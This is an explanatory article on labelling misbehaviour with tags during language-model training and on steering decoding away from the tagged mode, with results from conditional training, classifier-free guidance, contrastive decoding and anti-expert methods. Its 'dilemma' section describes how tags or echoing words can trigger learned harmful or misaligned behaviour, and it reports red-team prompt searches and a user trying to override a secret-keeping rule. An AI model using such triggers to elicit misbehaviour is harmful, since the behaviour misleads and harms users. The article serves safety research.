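# Steering a language model away from misbehaviour it has learned to label

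## What is a misbehaviour tag, and how can it be used in reverse?

A misbehaviour tag is a token or short marker that a developer attaches to training text to mark unwanted behaviour, such as an insult, a leaked telephone number or a lie. A language model trained on such text learns what tends to follow the tag and acquires a distinct way of writing, the labelled mode, which it uses when the tag precedes the text it has to continue. Developers who use tags mostly want to keep the model out of that mode. Some methods also use the mode as a reference point, computing what the model would write under the tag and pushing the actual output in the opposite direction.

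### How a language model writes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, it does this over billions of tokens. At each position in a document, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model to make that token more probable. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) explains that next-token prediction directly yields a text generator, and that the preference fine-tuning that usually follows reweights the generator's output towards responses with a high estimated reward.

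At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a token whose logit is 3 higher is about 20 times as probable.

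The decoder turns these probabilities into text by drawing one token at random according to them, appending it and repeating the process. Two settings commonly shape the draw. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a value below 1 favours the likelier tokens even more. Top-p sampling limits the draw to the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A developer can also add a constant to one token's logit, or ban the token by setting its probability to zero.

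Every prediction depends on the text so far. Supplying a particular opening in order to change what follows is called conditioning on a prefix, and much of its effect comes from what the prefix implies about the kind of text in hand. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simplified account. Suppose the training text comes from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. The model has to infer the source from the context, so the probability it gives to token $i$ as the next one is a weighted average:

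$$p(i) = w \, p_{\text{Reddit}}(i) + (1 - w) \, p_{\text{Wikipedia}}(i)$$

Here $p_{\text{Reddit}}(i)$ is the model's probability for the token given that the text comes from Reddit, and $p_{\text{Wikipedia}}(i)$ is the same for Wikipedia. The weight $w$ is the probability, given the context, that the source is Reddit. A few Reddit-like sentences raise $w$, so the model continues in that style.

### Training with tags

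Conditional training adds the missing label to the text. Suppose the seller of a car with a bad gearbox writes to two buyers. The seller tells the first, "The gearbox slips in third, so allow for a repair," and the second, "The gearbox is perfect, I had it checked last week." An annotator or an automatic classifier marks the second message as deceptive, and the developer puts a tag in front of it, such as the word DECEIT encoded as a single token. The model then trains on both messages by ordinary next-token prediction.

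Suppose that, after many such examples, the model gives "perfect" a probability of 0.6 after the words "The gearbox is" in deceptive text and 0.1 in honest text. Suppose also that it puts a weight of 0.2 on deception when an advertisement has no tag. The weighted average probability of "perfect" is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. Adding the deception tag raises it to 0.6, while a tag that marks honest text lowers it to 0.1.

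Deleting unwanted text like the second message is the obvious alternative to tagging it, and it can work. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model trained on unfiltered web text chose the misaligned action in 45% of one set of test questions, compared with 31% for a model trained on text with discussion of AI removed. Adding untagged documents about misbehaving AI systems, roughly 1% of the training tokens, raised the 45% to 51%. However, deletion also removes information and variety that a model learns from. Tagging is meant to let the model learn from the unwanted text without imitating it.

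*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes two roles that every training token, including a tag, plays. The model learns to predict the token as a target and to use it as context for what follows. Predicting the tag DECEIT teaches the model to recognise where deception is about to start, while using it as context teaches the model how deceptive text continues. The paper finds that the two roles can favour opposite tokens, so a tag that works well in one role may not work well in the other.

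### The founding experiment

Control tokens predate their use for safety. Castillo and colleagues trace them to work such as CTRL, a 2019 language model whose control codes came from a text's source, such as its web address. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that most later work on misbehaviour tags builds on. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, they tested whether a model could learn from undesirable text during pretraining without imitating it.

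They chose three behaviours that software can score cheaply:

- **toxic language**, which they scored sentence by sentence with a classifier called Detoxify;
- **personal information** such as names, email addresses and social security numbers, which a detector counted;
- **Python code that breaks PEP8**, the language's style guide, which a standard checking tool counted line by line.

Deception was not among them. The models were small even for 2023. They had 124 million parameters and the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 3.32 billion tokens of training text for each task.

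Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives. Filtering dropped the documents with the worst average scores. Conditional training put a "good" token before each sentence or line that passed a cut-off and a "bad" token before each that failed. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of every token in a failing segment. Reward-weighted regression kept all the text but gave better-scoring segments more influence, and advantage-weighted regression did the same after subtracting a learned estimate of the expected score at each token.

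Two details of the conditional version matter for later methods. The researchers left the tokens off a random 1% of segments so that the model would have some familiarity with untagged text. When generating text, they started the model from the good token and blocked it from producing the bad one. Because the model had also learned to predict the tokens, it could otherwise have produced the bad token partway through and continued with the kind of text that token marks.

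Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score (the classifier's probability that a text is toxic) by a factor of about 13, from 0.0141 for the ordinary model to 0.0011, over 4,096 samples. Starting early also helped. On personal information, a model trained conditionally throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for a model that had ordinary training for the first half of the text and feedback only in the second. Filtering did better than conditional training on code style, but it reduced general ability more on two of the three tasks.

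Conditional training had little effect on ability in ordinary language. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the conditionally trained toxicity model averaged 71.4 and the ordinary one 72.1. For the personal-information models, the conditionally trained one scored higher, at 72.5 to 72.1. The gap was wider in programming tests, where conditional training was no longer the clear leader, since filtering and the two regression methods matched or beat it.

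The results on resistance to hostile prompts are weaker. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search over ten rounds for prompts that would draw out the unwanted behaviour. On toxicity and personal information, the conditionally trained models kept an average score up to ten times lower than the ordinary models, but the scores kept rising from round to round with no clear plateau. Results for the single most effective prompts were mixed. For toxicity, the best prompt scored 0.96 against the ordinary model and 0.16 against the conditional one. The conditional model did worse on personal information, with 0.058 against the ordinary model's 0.036, and on code, with 0.71 against 0.41, though the code score also counts faults in the prompt itself.

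The bad token was also imprecise. For toxicity, the published cut-off implies that a sentence got the good token only when the classifier estimated its chance of being toxic at below about 0.06%. A good deal of harmless text was probably tagged as bad, which would make what the model learned to produce under the bad token in this experiment milder than the name suggests.

### Three uses of a tag

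The simplest use, which Korbak and colleagues adopted, is to keep the model away from the tag. During generation, the developer leaves out the misbehaviour tag or replaces it with a good tag, and usually bans the bad one. The decoder therefore never computes what the model would write under the misbehaviour tag. In the gearbox example, it uses the 0.1 that the honest tag gives to "perfect" and does not use the 0.6.

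A tag can also serve as a warning. Since the model has learned to predict the tag, the probability it gives the tag is a running estimate of whether misbehaviour is about to begin. The forum post *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* proposes using this to detect deception, but reports no experiment. The developer would record the probability of a deceit tag as a "warning light" just before setting it to zero. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, built a working version for harmful requests. They fine-tuned three chat models to predict a special token whenever a harmful answer was under way, and flagged an answer once the token's probability passed a threshold, 0.001 for two of the models and 0.01 for the third. A decoder can also act on such a signal. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini,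 Goyal and colleagues (2025) discard the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a harmfulness tag.

Subtraction instead uses the tag as context. The decoder predicts the next token twice, once with the tag in front and once without, and compares the two probabilities for each token. In the example, the tag raises the probability of "perfect" from 0.20 to 0.6, so the decoder lowers it below 0.20. A word that the tag makes less likely, such as "faulty", becomes more probable. Only this third use is negative guidance in the strict sense of a decoding rule that lowers the probability of the tokens the labelled mode favours.

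Good results from a good tag, such as the thirteenfold fall in toxicity, do not show that subtraction works, because the experiment did not test it. Subtraction needs the model's whole prediction under the tag to represent the misbehaviour reasonably well, whereas a warning needs only one reliable number at each position. If a bad token covered mostly harmless sentences, the decoder would have little misbehaviour to steer away from, and it would also steer away from some harmless text.

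### The dilemma

A tag works well for subtraction when it changes the model's predictions in a large and specific way, because the decoder steers away from that change. Anyone who puts the tag in front of a prompt and lets the model write can use the same change to elicit the misbehaviour. A tag that works better for subtraction therefore also elicits the behaviour more reliably.

A stronger tag increases both the benefit and the risk, but not necessarily at the same rate. The benefit depends on how much subtraction improves on the model's ordinary output and how much it degrades the text. The risk depends on who can supply the tag and what they could have obtained without it.

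Fine-tuning can make a model's misbehaviour depend heavily on a tag. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers enclosed between a start tag and an end tag. The models then gave coherent, harmful answers on subjects well beyond the training data when the tags were present, but returned to aligned answers when the tags were removed.

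Banning the tag blocks the most direct way to trigger the labelled mode, but there may be others. In the weighted average above, the context sets the weight on deception. If a few dishonest sentences in the prompt raised that weight from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of "perfect" would rise from 0.20 to 0.50, even without the tag.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found a leak of this kind in a 120-billion-parameter model in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They invented a new token, trained the model on documents saying that AI systems may misbehave where the token applies, and then fine-tuned it, with the token in its instructions, to give risky advice on money, medicine and extreme sports. Without the token, 21% of its answers to new questions of this sort were misaligned, against 49% for a comparison model that had not read the documents. When they told the model it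 was "in quarantine mode", using ordinary words that echoed the token's name, the rate rose to 51%. The same words had no such effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice, so they were triggering behaviour the model had learned from it.

Castillo and colleagues try to prevent this by giving their 3-billion-parameter model its labels through a separate channel that the text stream cannot alter, so a hostile prompt has no direct way to rewrite them. The channel carries 844 features, whereas Korbak and colleagues used two tokens. Whoever operates the channel can still steer the model towards a feature as well as away from it.

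## How does subtracting the tagged prediction change what the model writes?

Subtraction compares the model's predictions with and without the misbehaviour tag. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows what this comparison measures.

### From Bayes' theorem to a decoding rule

Let $x$ be the text so far, $w$ a possible next token, and $b$ the condition that the text carries the misbehaviour tag. The model supplies $p(w \mid x)$ without the tag and $p(w \mid x,b)$ with it. By Bayes' theorem,

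$$\frac{p(w \mid x,b)}{p(w \mid x)} = \frac{p(b \mid x,w)}{p(b \mid x)}$$

$p(b \mid x)$ is the probability that the text so far is of the tagged kind, and $p(b \mid x,w)$ is that probability after the token $w$ is added. Their ratio therefore measures how strongly $w$ indicates the tagged behaviour. In the gearbox example, the deception tag raises the probability of "perfect" from 0.20 to 0.6, a ratio of 3, so seeing "perfect" also triples the probability of deception, from 0.2 to 0.6. A developer can calculate this ratio from the model's two predictions, without a separate classifier.

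The decoder turns the ratio upside down, raises it to a power α (the guidance strength) and multiplies the ordinary probability by the result:

$$\hat p(w \mid x) \;\propto\; p(w \mid x)\left[\frac{p(w \mid x)}{p(w \mid x,b)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

The sign ∝ means the decoder divides all the values by their sum so they add up to 1. At α = 0 nothing changes. At α = 1 the decoder divides each token's probability by its ratio, and at larger α it divides by a higher power of the ratio.

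Bayes' theorem supplies the ratio, but dividing by a power of it is a design choice. To get text without the tag, it would be enough to multiply each token's probability by the probability that the text is *not* deceptive, which would recover the 0.1 probability that "perfect" has in honest text. Subtraction lowers the probability further. If "faulty" stands for every other word, with a probability of 0.8 ordinarily and 0.4 under the tag, then α = 1 reduces "perfect" to 0.04, so the guided model is less likely to write the word than an honest seller would be. This exaggerated difference from deceptive text can be useful when the tag has only a faint effect, and harmful when the word is necessary in honest text.

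### The same rule under two other names

In logarithms the rule becomes a subtraction:

$$\log \hat p(w \mid x) = (1+\alpha)\log p(w \mid x) - \alpha \log p(w \mid x,b) + \text{constant}$$

Researchers on image generation reached this formula by a different route. Early systems steered an image model with a separate classifier that scored how well a half-finished image fitted its label. In 2022, Ho and Salimans replaced the classifier with a comparison between the model's predictions with the prompt and with an empty one, and called the method classifier-free guidance (CFG). They used it to move images towards a prompt. As *VSF* (2025) recounts, users then discovered that they could make the model avoid an unwanted image by describing it in place of the empty prompt. Image software usually implements a "negative prompt" this way.

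Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, carried both forms over to language models. With $c$ as the wanted prompt and $\bar c$ as the negative one, and the text so far understood in both, their rule is

$$\log \hat p(w) = \log p(w \mid \bar c) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(w \mid c) - \log p(w \mid \bar c)\big]$$

If the ordinary text replaces $c$ and the tagged text replaces $\bar c$, the right-hand side becomes $\gamma \log p(w \mid x) - (\gamma-1)\log p(w \mid x,b)$. This is the rule above with γ = 1 + α, so a reported γ of 1.5 means a guidance strength of 0.5, and γ = 1 means no guidance.

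The rule also appears in anti-expert decoding. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, add the logits of an expert to those of a main model and subtract the logits of an anti-expert. In one variant they had no expert and let the main model take its place, which gives

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\, z^{-}\big)$$

where $z$ holds the main model's logits and $z^{-}$ the anti-expert's. A logit differs from a log-probability only by a constant that is the same for every token, and the softmax cancels it. The arithmetic is identical. What differs is the source of the unwanted prediction: a second model fine-tuned on toxic comments for Liu and colleagues, and the main model under its own tag for a developer who has trained with tags.

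The ordinary prediction, made without a tag, also depends on training. Sanchez and colleagues point out that an image model can make predictions without a prompt only if its developers hid the prompt during part of training. Language models learn to do this in normal training, because they constantly see text whose earlier context lies outside their window. A model trained on tagged text is closer to the image case. If every sentence in training carried a good or a bad tag, untagged text would be unfamiliar and the model's prediction for it would be unreliable. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of segments untagged, which would give a decoder some basis for comparing the tagged and untagged predictions.

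### An example with four tokens

Suppose only four tokens, A, B, C and D, can come next. The tag makes B more likely, A and C less likely, and the already improbable D almost impossible. At α = 1, the decoder squares each token's ordinary probability and divides the result by its probability under the tag. This gives 0.5²/0.2 = 1.25 for A, 0.129 for B, 0.396 for C and 0.001²/0.000001 = 1 for D. Dividing each value by their sum, 2.775, gives the probabilities in the table.

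| Token | Ordinary | Under the tag | Guided, α = 0.5 | Guided, α = 1 | α = 1 with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 60.8% | 45.1% | 70.4% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 15.1% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| C | 19.9% | 9.9999% | 21.6% | 14.3% | 22.3% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 2.4% | 36.0% | 0% |

The decoder lowers the probability of B from 30% to about 5%, as the developer wanted. But it also raises the probability of D, a token the model would ordinarily write once in a thousand times, to more than a third. At α = 2, the probability of D would be 99.6%.

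D gains probability because the rule depends on ratios, and the tag has made D a thousand times less likely. Among very rare tokens, small errors in the model's estimates can produce a ratio that large. Dividing by the tagged prediction puts no limit on how much D can rise, whereas multiplying by the probability that the text is not deceptive does, because a token can at best be certain proof of honesty. If the model put a weight of 0.2 on deception here too, multiplying would raise D only from 0.1% to 0.125%. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, many are in D's position at every step, and if one nonsensical token is chosen, it becomes part of the text that the model has to continue.

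### The plausibility cut-off

The usual remedy comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), in which Li, Holtzman and colleagues tried to improve the general quality of long texts. They measured repetition, coherence and fluency rather than harmful behaviour. Small language models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so they scored each token by its log-probability under a large model, OPT with 13 billion parameters, minus its log-probability under the smallest OPT model, with 125 million. They then searched for the continuation with the highest total score.

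The score is just the logarithm of the ratio, without the extra factor of $p(w \mid x)$ that negative guidance includes. It ranks tokens as negative guidance would at an extremely high α, so rare tokens are an even greater problem. Li and colleagues give a real example of a token like D. At one point in a text, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion and the small model gave it 8 in 100 trillion. Because the ratio was so large, this nonsensical token scored highest, far above the correct continuation, "1961".

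Their cut-off removes such tokens before any comparison takes place. The decoder keeps a token only if

$$p(w \mid x) \;\ge\; \beta \,\max_{v}\, p(v \mid x)$$

where the maximum is the probability of the likeliest token and β is a fraction, which Li and colleagues set at 0.1. In the four-token example, the likeliest token has 50%, so the threshold is 5%. D disappears, and A, B and C share the probability at about 70%, 7% and 22%. Liu and colleagues had used a similar safeguard a year earlier, limiting the candidates to the main model's own top-ranked tokens before they added or subtracted anything.

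With the cut-off in place, human judges found text from contrastive decoding more coherent than text from ordinary top-p sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse. The contrastive text was somewhat less varied, but the gap was smaller with the larger model.

The cut-off also prevents mistakes when the next token is obvious. After "unic", both the large and the small model give the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99. Their ratio is close to 1, so the score is close to zero, and without the cut-off worse endings could score higher. No other token reaches a tenth of 0.99, so the cut-off leaves "orn" as the only candidate and the comparison has no effect.

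This second effect is a weakness when steering a model away from misbehaviour. With a cut-off of 0.1, the decoder can only write tokens at least a tenth as probable as the likeliest one. Negative guidance can therefore change the choice only when the ordinary model gives no token a probability above about 91%. Above that level, no other token can meet the cut-off, so if the ordinary model gives a lie a 95% probability, the decoder must write it at any guidance strength.

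### Single tokens and whole texts

The derivation above concerned one token, whereas a developer cares about whole answers. The natural target applies the same rule to a complete text $y$:

$$P^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x,b)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

Guiding each token in turn only approximates this, because the decoder rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 after every token, and the number it divides by depends on the words already written. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) calls the step-by-step version "local" and the version that rescales once per text "global".

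The gearbox seller example shows how the step-by-step decoder differs from the whole-text rule. Suppose the message opens with "The gearbox is" or "The paint is", each with a probability of 0.5 with or without the tag. "The paint is" is always followed by "red". "The gearbox is" is followed by "perfect" or "faulty" with the earlier probabilities, which are 0.2 and 0.8 without the tag and 0.6 and 0.4 with it. At α = 1, the step-by-step decoder still chooses each subject half the time and writes "perfect" in 4% of the gearbox messages, so 2% of all messages contain the false claim. Under the whole-text rule, 62.5% of messages are about the gearbox, and 2.5% of all messages contain the false claim.

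The whole-text rule favours writing about the gearbox because honest and deceptive sellers say different things about it, so the model can write something a deceptive seller would be unlikely to write. The rule even produces slightly more false claims here than the approximation does, so a more exact decoder is not necessarily safer.

An exact next-token rule would have to account for everything that might follow each token. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) derives this for a simpler case, in which a decoder raises a single model's probabilities to a power. The correct probability of a token includes a sum over all its possible continuations, which the step-by-step version omits. The two versions agree only if the sum is the same for every possible next token. No decoder can compute this sum for long texts, because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Li and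 colleagues had the same problem and used token-by-token scores instead. CFG is also inexact in image models. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) prove that two common sampling procedures with CFG do not generate the distribution that the formula suggests.

It is possible to correct the error after the fact. *PoEM* (2026), which combines the predictions of several models, gives the exact relation between the two distributions:

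$$P^{*}(y) = P_{\text{step}}(y)\,\frac{\prod_t Z_t}{Z}$$

Here $P_{\text{step}}$ is the distribution that the step-by-step decoder samples from, $Z_t$ is the number it divides by at step $t$, and $Z$ is a single constant for all texts. In the seller's case, the divisor is 1.67 after "The gearbox is" and 1 after "The paint is". A developer can generate many texts and weight each by the product of its divisors. With sequential Monte Carlo, the decoder writes several partial texts in parallel and periodically replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies this method to combinations of language models.

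This extra work may not help much. *PoEM* tried the weighting on 64 responses to each of 16 prompts. The responses' reward hardly changed. In all six settings the whole-text version was further from the intended target than the ordinary decoder, and in five the difference was significant. The experiment measured rewards on short responses and had no misbehaviour tag, but it gives no reason to think that step-by-step guidance falls short mainly because it is approximate.

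### The cost of a second prediction

A tag at the front of the text changes the model's internal computation at every later position, so the decoder cannot compute the tagged prediction from the ordinary one. It has to run each new token through the network twice, once with the tag and once without it. It also has to keep two caches of intermediate results to avoid reprocessing the whole text at each step.

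Because CFG doubles the computation, Sanchez and colleagues compared a model using it with a model twice the size. Across nine benchmark tasks, they found no significant difference on five, while CFG did better on two and the larger model did better on two. They tested CFG as a way of strengthening a prompt, so their results don't show how the second pass would affect safety.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, avoid most of the extra computation. They add the words "OUTPUT ERROR" just before the token being predicted, and treat the resulting prediction as the one to avoid. The text before those words is the same in both versions, so both can use the same cache. They also make the second prediction only where the model is uncertain about the next token. A tag in front of each sentence, like the one Korbak and colleagues used, would allow a similar saving, since the two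 versions would differ only from the start of the current sentence. A separate anti-expert can also save computation by being much smaller than the main model, which isn't possible with a tag because the labelled mode is part of the main model.

### Classifier-free guidance on text

In most of their experiments, Sanchez and colleagues used CFG to make a model follow its prompt more closely. They moved away from the prediction the same model made without the prompt, and measured accuracy. At γ = 1.5, three families of models improved on most standard benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% scored by PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. But on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the same LLaMA model fell from 56.0% to 52.7%, and nearly every model lost a point or two on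 WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to.

One experiment used an actual negative prompt. The researchers took the standard system prompt (the instructions a developer places ahead of the user's message) for GPT4All, a small open chat model, and edited it to demand, for example, a sad or an enthusiastic response. The edited version was the wanted prompt and the standard version was the negative one, so subtracting the prediction made from the standard version leaves mainly the effect of the edit. Asked for an enthusiastic account of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the ordinary model gave a dry summary, while the guided model at γ = 5 began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

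In a blind comparison, 71 people cast 611 votes on pairs of answers, one with guidance and one without. At γ = 3, the best setting, they judged the guided answer to follow the system prompt better 75% of the time. They judged it more relevant to the user's question 52% of the time, so relevance did not suffer, though it declined from γ = 4 upwards. The votes were spread across several guidance strengths, so the 75% figure is based on only some of them. The result shows that subtraction can amplify the difference between two instructions, which steering with a tag requires. But the negative prompt was harmless, so the model had no bad behaviour to avoid.

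Strong guidance reduced accuracy on tasks with a right answer. On two sets of arithmetic problems, a little guidance made step-by-step solutions better formed and more often correct. With strong guidance, the solutions still ended in a properly formed answer, but fewer of the answers were right. In programming, a 350-million-parameter model solved 11.0% of tasks at the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. Given 100 attempts per task, it solved 22.0% without guidance and 17.6% at γ = 2. Guidance concentrates the probability on fewer tokens, so repeated attempts are more alike, and the model no longer solves some problems that it used to solve occasionally.

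Human judges liked the tone best at γ = 3, but programming had already deteriorated at a much lower strength. To suppress misbehaviour in an assistant that also writes code, a developer would have to find one strength that works for both purposes or vary it from token to token, as later methods do.

### Results with newer models

*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that developers have not widely adopted CFG for running large language models. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that one reason, besides the extra computation, is that CFG does not reliably improve answers. They tested five models that reason at length before answering, on questions in science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Plain CFG at every token, with "OUTPUT ERROR" as the negative prompt and a strength of 1.5 on the γ scale, raised the average score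 of the weakest model from 61.7 to 65.2. It barely changed the scores of two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and it lowered the score of the largest, with 32 billion parameters, from 88.7 to 86.0.

Guiding only the uncertain tokens worked better. With one fixed uncertainty threshold, all five models improved by 0.9 to 9.3 points, although the decoder intervened on at most a third of the tokens. Part of the largest gain came from stopping the model from repeating itself endlessly on one test. On a mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter model did worse when guidance was limited to tokens where it was already fairly confident. The plausibility cut-off also weakens guidance where the model is confident.

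Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied a problem closer to safety, which is whether a model follows its system prompt when a user's message distracts from it or conflicts with it. They combined CFG with Li and colleagues' cut-off at a tenth. The negative prompt was the same conversation without the system prompt, or without just its rules. In one test, the model hosts a guessing game and must not reveal the answer, "submarine", to a user who claims that it is now fine to repeat it. Only the wanted prompt includes the rule against repeating the answer, so subtracting the negative prompt's prediction amplifies the rule's effect on the model's predictions.

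The researchers tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and on a version they had trained further. Part of that training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model from pairs of a better and a worse answer. The table gives the percentage of tests each model passed without guidance and at γ = 1.5.

| What the test measures | Original model | With CFG | Further-trained model | With CFG |
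|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the system prompt amid examples of unrelated tasks | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| Following precise instructions in the system prompt | 66.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| Guarding an access code against attackers, while still accepting it | 55.4 | 59.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Handling ordinary requests, some of which conflict with the system prompt | 51.9 | 54.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
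| Obeying rules against users who try to override them | 62.3 | 63.5 | 85.3 | 85.9 |

On the original model, guidance (CFG) clearly helped with distraction and precise instructions, but its gains on the other three tests were within the margin of error. Two of those three tests involve a hostile user, the situation in which a safety measure matters most. There, the extra training (DPO) helped far more than guidance, raising rule-following from 62.3% to 85.3%. Guidance added almost nothing after that training, perhaps because DPO had already taught the model much of the contrast between good and bad answers that guidance tries to exploit during generation.

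Mu and colleagues also varied the cut-off and report that it brought "modest gains". But they tested this on the further-trained model, where guidance had little effect with or without the cut-off, so their comparison is a poor guide to how much the cut-off matters when the subtraction is strong.

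## How well do separate bad models and bad prompts work as something to steer away from?

Most experiments on negative guidance used models that had no misbehaviour tag, so researchers had to get the unwanted prediction another way. Some trained a separate model, called an anti-expert, on bad text. Others gave the main model a prompt that described or requested the bad behaviour. Researchers first used both approaches around 2020 and 2021 to steer GPT-2 away from offensive language, and have since used bad prompts on chat models that already refuse many harmful requests.

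### A toxic model as the anti-expert

Liu and colleagues made their anti-expert from public comments that human annotators had rated for toxicity. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. Another copy, the expert, learned from 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked. The main model, GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters, stayed as it was. At each step the decoder combined the logits of all three:

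$$\hat p = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

Here $z$ comes from the main model, $z^{+}$ from the expert and $z^{-}$ from the anti-expert. The researchers set α to 2.

They tested the method on 10,000 harmless sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection taken from web text. The model wrote 25 short continuations of each opening, and Google's Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored them for toxicity. The main measure was how often at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more. They measured fluency by the perplexity of the continuations under a larger GPT-2 model, where lower is better.

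| Method | At least one toxic output in 25 | Perplexity | Variety (distinct three-word sequences, relative to length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 trained further on clean web text | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| Main model with anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| Main model with small expert and anti-expert | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.83 |
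| Main model with large expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The non-toxic expert did little by itself, although it had learned from more than a million harmless comments. Subtracting the anti-expert alone helped far more, reducing the rate from 52.0% to 19.1%, but it doubled the perplexity and made the text less varied. Using both models reduced the rate to 12.8% and raised the perplexity only from 25.5 to 32.4.

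Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to a less effective contrast between the main model and the anti-expert. Online comments differ from other web text in more than toxicity; for example, they often address the reader as "you". Suppose the anti-expert gives "you" a logit 2 higher than the main model does. With the anti-expert alone and α = 2, the decoder lowers that logit by 4, which makes "you" about 55 times less likely relative to words on which the two models agree. An expert trained on harmless comments would favour "you" to a similar degree, so using both models would cancel this effect and leave mainly the difference in toxicity.

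The researchers also used the method to control sentiment, with an expert and an anti-expert trained on film reviews. They chose openings that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25. Using both models made 36% of the continuations positive, while using the anti-expert alone made only 4% positive. Avoiding a toxic word is fairly easy because many harmless words can usually replace it. Steering away from bad text works less well when only a few continuations would be acceptable.

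Human judges found a smaller reduction in toxicity than the classifier measured. They compared pairs of continuations for 120 openings and rated the guided text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than they rated it more toxic. They rated the two equally fluent. Part of the gap arises because the judges compared randomly chosen continuations, most of which were probably harmless either way, while the classifier's figure depends on the most toxic of 25. Liu and colleagues also warn that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities or is written by members of racial minorities.

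The method needs little data. When the researchers trained the expert and anti-expert on 40,960 tokens, or about 650 comments, toxicity fell to roughly the level of GeDi, the strongest earlier method in their comparison. The training took about three minutes on one graphics processor. More data gave better results.

The anti-expert doesn't have to come from the main model either. Liu and colleagues used their GPT-2 pair to steer Ada, a small GPT-3 model, which they could access only through OpenAI's interface. The interface gave probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so they adjusted only those. The chance of at least one toxic output fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. An outsider can do this only if the provider reveals enough of the model's probabilities and all the models divide text into the same tokens.

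### GeDi: a tagged model that guides another

GeDi (Krause et al., 2020) is the closest of these early methods to a misbehaviour tag. It guides a large language model with a smaller one trained on text with labels such as toxic and non-toxic. The smaller model learns a mode for each label, but the larger model, which writes the text, is never trained on the labels.

At each step, the guide predicts the next token under each label. For each possible token, Bayes' theorem turns the two predictions into the probability that the text will count as non-toxic if that token comes next. The decoder raises this probability to a power that sets the strength of the steering, then multiplies the result by the larger model's probability for the token.

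With a power of 1, this is the gentler alternative to subtraction from the gearbox example. It lowers the probability of "perfect" to 10%, the same as in honest text, rather than to 4%, and it does not boost very rare tokens excessively.

In Liu and colleagues' test, GeDi nonetheless did worse than a pair of models the same size as its guide. It scored 21.7% on toxicity against the pair's 12.5%, and its perplexity was 60.0 against 32.5. They concluded that combining the models' predictions directly works better than using them to estimate a label. But the comparison does not isolate that choice, because they used the guide that Krause and colleagues had released with its recommended settings, which include a penalty on repeated words that may have raised the perplexity.

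### Can a model recognise behaviour from a description?

An anti-expert needs labelled examples. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) asked whether a description of the behaviour could replace those examples. That works only if the model already associates the description with the right kind of text, so they first tested whether it does.

In the self-diagnosis test, the model reads a text in quotation marks followed by a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" The researchers compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They tested six attributes that Perspective API scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring texts from a large set of GPT-2 outputs.

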